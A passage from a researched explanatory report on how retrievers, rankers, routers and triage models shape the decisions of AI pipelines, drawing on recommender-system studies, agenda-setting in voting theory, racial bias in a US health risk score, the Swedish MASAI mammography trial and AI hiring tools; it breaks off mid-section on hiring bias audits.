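# How retrievers, rankers, routers and triage models shape the outcomes of AI systems

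## How a component that does not decide can change the outcome

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which each component works on what the previous one passes on. The last component is the decider, the person or model that makes the final choice. The components before it are upstream components, which fetch, sort, score or forward information but don't make the final choice. Because the decider works only on what reaches it, an upstream component can cause a bad outcome, even though the decider is the obvious place to look for the fault.

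A traveller books a hotel room through a website that lists several thousand hotels. A retriever, which fetches a small set of items from a large collection, finds two hundred hotels with an available room. A ranker puts them in order, and another component attaches a "great value" badge to some. The traveller reads the first dozen entries and freely chooses one, without seeing the thousands of other hotels on the site. If the room is noisy and the traveller complains, a triage model may score the complaint to determine how soon anyone examines it, and a router, which chooses the model or process that handles a request, sends it to a chatbot or a member of staff.

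Commercial recommender systems divide the work in much the same way. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early stage that cuts a huge catalogue down to a small pool. This stage favours recall, the share of relevant items that it keeps. Slower, more accurate ranking models then remove the irrelevant items.

In symbols, the outcome is

Y = D(order(filter(C)))

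Here C is the set of all options, which is every hotel on the site. The function filter returns a part of C, and order arranges that part in a sequence. The decider, D, receives only this sequence and returns one option, Y. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) defines the ranker with the same restriction. The ranker picks only from the candidate pool, but the loss compares its pick with the best item in the whole catalogue, so even a perfect ranker can score badly.

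Economists have a similar formula. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI adviser with consistent preferences that picks the best item from I(S), its own reading of the menu S, and they compare that reading to a retrieval step. Unlike a filter, the reading can also add items that were never on the menu, such as a political science paper when the user asked for economics. They show that an observer who sees only the recommendations often cannot recover the preferences behind them. In one of their three-option examples, the observer can learn that the adviser ranks x above y but nothing about where z ranks. The adviser may have considered z and preferred another option, or it may never have considered z.

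### Four routes of influence

Two of the routes appear in the formula. An upstream component can leave options out, and it can reorder the rest. The position effect is the change in an option's chance of being chosen that comes only from its position in the list. If the decider treats all positions alike, this effect is zero and the order doesn't matter.

A component can also attach a score or label that the decider sees. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that authority often begins here, before any final decision, when need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such a score can influence the decider. They studied a pipeline that flags suspicious Bitcoin transactions, in which a language model judges each transaction from the evidence and an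 earlier detector's risk score. When they changed the score from 0.10 to 0.90 and kept the evidence identical to the byte, all four language models they tried followed the score every time on 24 real transactions.

That result needs careful interpretation. The pipeline's prompt required the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier derived from the score, and the transaction data consisted of anonymous features that mean little to a reader, so it was reasonable to defer to the detector. On cases with the facts written out in plain language, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed its verdict with the score only 15% of the time, compared with 96% for the smaller model that the pipeline used. Hiding the score did not solve the problem either, because another agent had gathered the evidence with the score in view, and traces of its search, such as the number of wallets it looked up, still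 revealed whether the score had been high or low.

The last way a component can change the outcome is by choosing who or what decides. A router does this by replacing D itself. If the chatbot can offer only a voucher and the member of staff can refund the whole stay, the router's choice between them largely determines whether the stay is refunded, even though the router does not decide on the refund.

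With all four routes in place the formula becomes Y = D<sub>r</sub>(label(order(filter(C)))), where r is the router's pick.

### Why recall caps what a decider can do

No decider, however capable, can choose an option that the filter does not pass to it. The share of cases in which the decider picks the right option therefore cannot exceed the filter's recall, which is the share of cases in which the right option reaches the decider.

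*What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) uses a simple experiment to show that what memory keeps limits what retrieval can find. An agent reads ten facts, has room to keep five, and later gets a question about one of the ten. When it kept the five most recent, the needed fact was still in memory for 46.8% of questions. Word-overlap search, a neural retriever, and an oracle that always surfaces the fact if it is there each found it for 46.8% of questions. On real paragraphs and questions, with the same limited memory, the neural retriever beat word overlap by 1.7 percentage points, but no selection method found the needed information more often than memory had kept it.

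Huang also put a language model at the end of the chain and asked it 300 questions. For 158 questions, the fact never reached the model, and for another 38 it did but the model still answered wrongly. The model answered 109 questions correctly in total, so it got five right without the fact, presumably by guessing.

Those five answers point to an exception. The cap holds when the task is to pick an item, because an employer, for example, has no other source for an applicant whose file never arrived. But a language model answering a question is not always picking an item. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that when a processing step lost the answer from the key document, accuracy fell by less than the loss would suggest, because the model could answer some questions from its training and others from different documents.

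The decider is limited by recall at its own input, measured after any step that cuts the retrieved text. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined questions for which the retriever had found every relevant document. In 27% of them, a later step removed the answer when it cut the text to the length allowed for the model's input. Some loss also comes from the retriever's design. Most retrievers represent each document as a single fixed-length list of numbers, and *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for any given length, such a retriever can never return some combinations of documents together as its top results.

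A retriever can limit the quality of a system's answers, but a better retriever does not always improve them. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs a small language model on the device. When its developers swapped in a better retriever, the precision of retrieval (the share of fetched passages that were relevant) rose from 0.270 to 0.396, but the share of key facts in the final answers stayed at around 0.125. Without retrieval, that share was 0.178. The small model was the bottleneck, and the retriever had little influence on the answers in either direction.

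### A screener and an even-handed decider

Two groups each have 50 qualified applicants for a job. A screener forwards 45 from the first group and 20 from the second to a decider. The decider hires 20% of the qualified applicants it sees from each group, so it hires 9 from the first and 4 from the second.

The screener causes the whole gap of five. A qualified person in the first group had a 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% chance of a job, and one in the second group had a 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% chance. An auditor who examined only the decider would compare 9 out of 45 with 4 out of 20, get 20% both times, and find nothing wrong.

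*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proves the general rule that the ratios between groups multiply from stage to stage. Here the second group's rate is 0.44 of the first group's at screening and 1.0 of it at hiring, so it is 0.44 overall. The proof requires screening rates to be measured among people who are good at the job, a condition that often fails in practice because a screener usually judges who looks good on paper. An excellent candidate can have a bad CV because nobody explained how to write one. A screener that treats all good CVs alike can therefore still reject a larger share of the able people in one group.

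To repair the damage, the decider would have to hire 9 of the 20 people it sees from the second group, a rate of 45%, and it would need information about what the screener had done. If the screener had let through only 5, hiring all of them would still leave the group four short. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) calls such a set of candidates "irrecoverably unfair".

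### Influence and misalignment

Counterfactual influence is how much outcomes change when someone replaces one component with a stated reference and keeps everything else fixed. With a reference screener that forwards 45 people from each group, the decider hires 9 from each. With one that forwards everybody, the decider hires 10 from each. Both references close the gap, but the first adds five hires and the second adds seven, so readers need to know the reference to interpret an influence figure. Chaughule and colleagues make the auditor fix the reference in advance, as a "null policy" for each component. Under these policies, a judge that is off abstains and a rule that is off never fires.

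With that method, Chaughule and colleagues found that the Bitcoin pipeline's judge, which writes the justifications, had little effect on which transactions the system flagged. About 94% of the credit for flags went to a fixed rule that flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a score of at least 0.90. When they raised the risk score in the judge's prompt from low to high, the judge went from flagging nothing to flagging everything, but the share of transactions flagged by the whole system changed by only 3.7 percentage points. A later check threw out most of the judge's flags, and the wallet rule decided the rest.

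They found the opposite in a published system that looks for attacks in computer logs. There a graph model selects suspicious activity and a language model writes a report on each selection. Given all 26 candidates, 18 of them harmless, the language model described every one as an attack. The upstream selection was the only thing separating attacks from ordinary activity. (The test was small and used a weaker language model than the system's developers had.)

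Misalignment is the gap between the outcomes a system produces and those that the people it should serve would want. A component can have a lot of influence and no misalignment, as a good spam filter does. In Huang's memory experiment, a filter that separated relevant facts from irrelevant ones raised the survival rate of needed facts from 46.8% to 70.3%, though it used labels that no real agent would have.

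Influence becomes misalignment when the component pushes towards something that those people do not want, even if nobody intends harm. *From Models to Systems* (2024) points out that developers may have optimised the retrieval stage for an entirely different target from that of the final stage. For example, a hotel retriever trained to get clicks will favour striking photographs even when the traveller wants a quiet room. A component with badly chosen aims does little damage, however, if it has almost no influence.

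### What voting theory already knew

Political scientists studied a version of this problem in the 1970s, in which a committee decides and an agenda setter acts before it. The simplest case has three voters and three options. One voter prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each voter's preferences are consistent.

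Now let someone without a vote choose the order, with the winner of the opening vote going on to face the remaining option.

| Opening vote | Winner | Final vote | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The setter gets any result by holding the favourite back until the end.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows how far this power goes. Suppose the options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads, and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal point. Unless some point beats every other, which almost never happens, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting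 Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to far more general preferences.

An agenda setter has less power in practice than the theorem suggests. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what the setter needs: knowledge of every voter's preferences, voters who vote sincerely at each step and respond to tiny differences, and freedom over the number and order of votes. If the rules put the status quo to a vote last, as they normally do in parliaments in the British and American tradition, the setter can get only outcomes that beat it. When voters' views nearly share a common centre, moving the result far from that centre can take an impractical number of votes.

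*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows that a setter can change the outcome even when voters' preferences form no cycle. The setter in its model wants the largest possible budget and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose a single voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If refusal means a budget of 80, the voter will accept anything up to 120. If refusal means 40, the limit is 160, and if it means zero, the limit is 200. The further the fallback is below 100, the larger the budget the setter can get, but if the fallback is 100 or more, the setter can get no more than the fallback itself. Oregon school districts had a real fallback of this kind, since the budget a district could levy without a vote depended on its spending in 1916.

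In one real case, Plott and Levine deliberately shaped the agenda for their flying club's vote on which aircraft to own, a question on which they had their own opinions. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they report experiments indicating that the club's decision was no accident, and conclude that within some range of circumstances control of the agenda alone can control the result.

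How much of this carries over to a pipeline depends on the decider, because the voting example assumes one whose preferences are cyclic. A person who firmly prefers A to B to C, and who compares every pair put forward, ends up with A under all three agendas in the table. Language models are not always that firm. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models for repeated pairwise choices on four tasks and found cycles that no single ranking with random noise could explain. In one set of moral dilemmas, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. They suggest that a model may contain several consistent orderings and that its answers combine them, much as a vote does. For Gemma 3 12B, one ordering was enough on three of the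 four tasks.

Such cycles occur in a minority of cases. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found them in about 4 to 8% of cases when GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three models, and in 21 to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. None of these is a current model. Even so, a ranker that could steer its decider only through cycles would have limited influence, and the effect of order probably comes more from position effects, which the voting models leave out.

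The take-it-or-leave-it result needs weaker assumptions about the decider. It holds even when the decider's preferences are perfectly consistent, provided that the proposer controls what is on offer and refusing leaves the decider with a poor alternative. A retriever's short list fits that description better than a sequence of votes does. The result also suggests that an upstream component has less influence when the decider has a decent fallback. A traveller who can open another website, or an agent that can run a second search through a different index, can turn down a bad list.

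## Medical triage: a biased risk score and a breast-screening trial

Hospitals rarely have enough nurses and specialists to give every patient the same attention, so some use triage models to decide who gets more. In the United States, a commercial risk score selected White patients for extra care over many Black patients who were sicker. In Sweden, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Their reading workload fell by almost half, and they found more cancers. In both cases, people could overrule the model.

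### A risk score that predicted cost

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools were then scoring about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

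The hospital applied two thresholds to the score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th, their doctor received information from health records and insurance claims, along with a prompt to consider enrolment. The lower threshold therefore acted as a filter, because the doctor made the decision but received no prompt for patients below it.

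Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Around the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Diagnosis counts can understate illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients at the same score.

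The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race as an input. The racial gap came from the choice to predict costs.

Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. A model trained on such records predicts this lower cost and gives Black patients lower scores, so on average they have to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. Whatever cutoff the hospital sets, some Black patients just below it are sicker than White patients just above it.

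Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Transport, work, childcare and distrust of the health system can keep even insured people from seeing a doctor. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

A common test for bias would have missed the problem. A score R is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome Y if

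E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

This condition means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome, Y. It roughly held when Y was cost, but not when Y was illness. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but cost was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

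Using cost had some justification, since the programme aimed partly to save money and insurers already had good cost data. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it evaluated ten that were widely used. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises. They increase spending on some services, such as primary care, and do not reduce costs overall. Predicting avoidable emergencies, or illness itself, would better fit the purpose of preventing crises.

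The same problem can arise wherever a convenient record replaces what people want to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues give the example of policing software that predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look.

### What a different target would change

To estimate how many Black patients the score was leaving out, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above a threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, stresses that this increase was simulated and does not measure the effect of a correction in practice.

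A second experiment better shows what a new target can achieve. The researchers trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Predicted quantity | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
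| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which still accounted for a large share of total costs. The increase is smaller than in the simulation. The simulation used patients' measured illnesses and only replaced White patients with Black ones, whereas a working model has to forecast illness and rank all patients.

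The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. When the maker and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost and kept the rest of the modelling process the same, that excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### How far the doctors corrected the score

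Only 1.3% of the yearly patient records in the study belonged to someone enrolled in the programme, so even a score in the top 3% did not guarantee a place. Enrolment depended partly on how doctors responded to the score and on administrative criteria, such as whether the patient lived in a nursing home.

Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with a simulation that kept the real enrolment rate at each score level but picked patients at random within each level. The simulated group was 18.3% Black, a difference small enough to be chance. Any knowledge the doctors added barely changed the racial make-up of the programme.

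They could have changed it much more. If the programme had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black. Ignoring the cost score and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health overall would have raised this to 29.2%. Most of the possible correction was therefore available without changing the score or the number of patients taken from each level.

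The doctors could still have selected many of the sicker patients, whereas the screener in the previous section's hiring example could remove so many candidates that no later decision could repair the loss. One likely obstacle is that a doctor considers patients one at a time and can't see how ill the hospital's other patients with similar scores are. The doctors also didn't have the illness predictions used in the simulation.

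### The MASAI trial

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could reserve the second reading for the women most likely to have cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 105,934 women who took part at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022.

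After a woman's images were taken, a computer randomly assigned them to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. Neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew the assignment, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after their own reading. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They made the final decision and could take difficult cases to a meeting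 of two radiologists.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers per woman in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

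The trial also counted interval cancers, because more detections do not show how many cancers the radiologists missed. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026) gives the counts as 82 and 93.

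The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and its aim was to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its aim. This result supports the view that AI-supported reading is about as safe as double reading, but does not establish that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

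Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338 / (338 + 82). Any extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, including one that would never have made the woman ill.

That matters because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm. It is partly reassuring that the least aggressive type of early cancer, low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, was equally common in both groups, with three cases in each. But Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused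 illness.

### What triage alone can explain

The fall in workload follows from the triage rule. The AI gave 7.2% of examinations the top score, so the rule required about 107 readings per 100 women instead of 200. This 46% cut is close to the 44% the trial recorded.

The extra cancers detected are harder to attribute to triage. Compared with standard practice, the triage rule removed some second readings and added none. Unless radiologists read better because they had fewer images, the gain must have come from other parts of the AI support: the visible scores, the marks, or the instruction about the riskiest 1%.

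Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to influence the radiologists, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know an image is low-risk and miss fewer cancers when they know it is high-risk. They still used their own judgment, and called back only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%.

Other studies weakly support the same conclusion. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies covering about a million examinations. Screening that used AI for triage found about as many cancers as conventional reading, with a ratio of 1.02. In two studies where the AI only showed marks or scores to radiologists, the ratio was 1.31, but the confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 1.91. Most of the triage results came from simulations on old images. Both display studies compared periods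 before and after the AI was introduced, so other changes could have contributed to their results.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from radiologists while they read the mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a much smaller gain than in MASAI. Radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's output, which may account for some of the difference, but the two trials also used different software.

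Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (2026) that her team is now running the AI on the standard group's images. The team can then compare how radiologists with and without AI support read images with similar scores. That should show where the AI changed their decisions, but telling the effect of the marks from that of the scores would probably require a trial in which some radiologists see only the marks or only the scores.

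### What happened to cases ranked low

The American score predicted spending, which was a worse guide to illness for Black patients than for White patients. Transpara instead estimated the risk of cancer, and the trial checked the outcome against laboratory examination of tissue. Women want screening to help them avoid serious illness and death. Cancer found at screening is still a proxy for that, but a much closer one than spending was for illness.

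The two systems also treated people with low scores differently. An American patient below the 55th percentile could have several untreated illnesses without the system prompting a doctor to consider the programme. A Swedish woman with the lowest possible score still had a radiologist look at her mammogram, although the triage model could reduce the attention she received. The follow-up for interval cancers also covered women with low scores, so the trial could detect mistakes among them.

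In some of the systems that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the AI declares low-risk examinations normal and no radiologist reads them. In a Swedish simulation using 14,772 examinations, leaving those with the lowest scores unread reduced detection from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 examinations, or about six fewer cancers in total. The share of women called back also fell, from 3.6% to 2.8%, so a health service might still consider the trade-off worthwhile.

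A human reader is only a partial safeguard, because a reassuring AI score can make the reader less careful. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The test included unusually many AI errors, so the drop may differ in size in ordinary screening. Still, the result indicates that the MASAI patients most exposed to a mistake were women with a cancer that the AI scored low, whose only radiologist could see that score.

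Such mistakes did not make the AI group's overall results worse, but they could be concentrated in particular types of cancer or groups of women. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the standard group. That difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether lobular cancers tend to get low AI scores, but an earlier study did not support this.

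The trial could not test for a racial gap like the one in the American score, because Swedish clinics do not routinely record race or ethnicity. Up to 35% of the women in the target population had an immigrant background.

### Medical triage since 2019

Practice has changed most clearly in breast screening. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions and other parts of Europe have started to use AI-supported reading. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), calls MASAI a milestone and sees a future role for AI-supported reading, but notes that the fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

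Results from routine use are also encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) describes a German study of 463,094 women in which screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The share of women called back hardly changed. In a Danish study, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and radiologists' workload fell by a third. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

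Triage models can also select people for an extra test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024), an AI system scored mammograms that radiologists had judged clear. Women with scores in the top 6.9% could join the trial, which randomly offered some of them an MRI scan. The health systems behind the American care programmes assumed that the patients with the greatest predicted needs would benefit most from extra care. A trial that randomises the extra care among people with high scores, as ScreenTrustMRI did, can measure whether they benefit.

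Outside breast screening, the evidence is more mixed. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the treatment team through a group messaging system. Clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner, but the trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better. As in MASAI, the intervention combined several changes, and faster messaging could have accounted for some of the time saved without the AI.

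A weak triage model can stay in use for a long time, as the Epic Sepsis Model did. It alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that staff see alerts one patient at a time, which makes a high overall failure rate hard to notice.

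*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a model in use treats groups of patients unequally. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues introduced a measure, AEquity, that uses learning curves (how a model's performance changes as it gets more data) to look for bias in the data behind a health algorithm. Hospitals could run such a check before a model starts scoring patients, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in a product already in wide use.

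## Hiring: screening and ranking before a person chooses

A municipality commissioned an assessment of how an AI recruitment tool would fit into its hiring before deciding whether to adopt it. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) uses the case to compare three ways of installing the tool. In all three, the software is the same and a hiring manager makes the final choice from a short list. They differ in how much the staff can still decide before that point.

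### One tool, three designs

When the municipality fills a senior post, a recruiter and the hiring manager each read the CVs and score every candidate on a four-point scale. They then meet to agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates take a personality test and are interviewed, the recruiter checks their references, and the hiring manager picks one candidate.

The tool rejects applicants who lack a mandatory requirement, interviews the others by chat, scores their answers and produces a ranked list. It does not use CVs in the scoring. It counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

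| Design | What the AI does | What staff do before the interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor aid | Takes in applications and removes people who lack a mandatory requirement | Score every remaining candidate, then meet to choose a shortlist |
| Ranking for the meeting | Also scores and ranks the remaining candidates | Meet to choose a shortlist, with the AI's ranking and scores in front of them |
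| Cut-off | Also removes everyone below a set point in the ranking | Nothing |

Suppose 100 applicants meet the mandatory requirements and ten can get an interview. If the AI is a minor aid, the recruiter and the manager assess all 100 and come to the meeting with their own opinions.

When the AI ranks the candidates, the people at the meeting can still choose any ten of the 100, but none of them has scored the candidates. Accepting the AI's top ten takes no effort, while moving someone up from 40th place requires reading that person's scored answers and arguing for their place in the top ten. Brännström and colleagues expect this design to encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly.

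When only the ten top-ranked candidates get interviews, the AI chooses those ten. The interviewers still use their judgment on them, and the hiring manager still makes the final choice, but neither can pick the candidate in 11th place. The software acts as a filter, so its recall limits how well the staff can hire.

Brännström and colleagues also rated which questions each person involved could answer. When the AI is a minor aid, a recruiter can tell whether any given candidate meets the criteria. When the AI ranks candidates, the recruiter can only partly tell, and when it applies a cut-off, the recruiter can't tell at all for the candidates it removes. But without the AI, someone handling an appeal could not check whether staff had followed the procedure, because the municipality's selection meetings left no formal record. Stored AI scores would allow a partial check.

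The assessment also found that the tool sent a minority of candidates to human evaluators instead of scoring them automatically, and its output did not show recruiters which ones. The human evaluators took a candidate's earlier answers into account, while the AI scored each answer separately, so equal scores could mean different things. After the assessment, the supplier had to disclose which candidates its evaluators had scored.

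All of this is an analysis of structure, based on documents and more than ten hours of interviews, from before anyone had put the tool into use. It establishes what staff could see and change under each design, but contains no data on whom they would hire or how often they would accept the ranking. (Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that did the paid assessment.)

### Reviewers who see a candidate and defer

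Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how closely people follow a biased recommendation. They recruited 575 people online in the United States and had them choose candidates for 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and half were low paid, such as housekeeper and food preparer.

In each task, a participant saw five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people for the next stage. Four candidates were about equally qualified men, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to favour one group by taking two people from it and one from the other. The researchers dropped trials in which people chose the unqualified candidate or the software had shown the wrong recommendations, then analysed the remaining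 1,526 choices by 528 people.

The AI was simulated, which let them set its bias. At the moderate level, it favoured White candidates as often as three real language models had when ranking similar CVs, or favoured the other group equally often. At the severe level, it recommended only one group. These are the results for the well-paid jobs, averaged over the three racial comparisons:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people favoured White candidates |
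| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without the AI, people showed no preference. With it, they reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly and followed a severe one about 90% of the time. For low-paid jobs, the figure for severe bias was about 85%.

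A low opinion of the AI did little to reduce its influence on people's choices. Among participants who called its recommendations poor, the chance of favouring White candidates for a well-paid job still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only candidates from the other group. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias moved choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 when it went against them. People may be better at noticing a bias they have been warned about than one they don't expect.

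Taking an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how quickly someone links racial groups with high or low status, may have helped. For well-paid jobs, participants who took the test before choosing candidates favoured Black and Hispanic candidates about 13% more than those who took it afterwards. This is weak evidence that the test makes people less likely to follow a biased AI, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and the figures pool trials with every kind of recommendation, including trials with none. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference.

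The experiment also made it easy to defer to the AI, because the four main candidates were equally good. Following its recommendation never meant choosing a worse candidate, and a recommendation is a natural way to break a tie. Professional recruiters with more time and something at stake might behave differently.

EU Policy Lab (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. They largely ignored the advice and decided in line with their own prejudices, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable. EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that they were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Unlike the American participants, who passed on the AI's bias, the European professionals often substituted their own, so a reviewer can act independently of a ranking without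 correcting it.

### How biased the screening models are

The harm from deferring to a ranking depends on what the ranking gets wrong. A US lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, alleges discrimination by screening software. But Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the American experiment, told the University of Washington (2025) that researchers find it almost impossible to get real hiring data. Most audits therefore use invented applicants.

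Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job adverts. The two applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was distinctively Black on one and distinctively White on the other. For each application, the model answered yes or no on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

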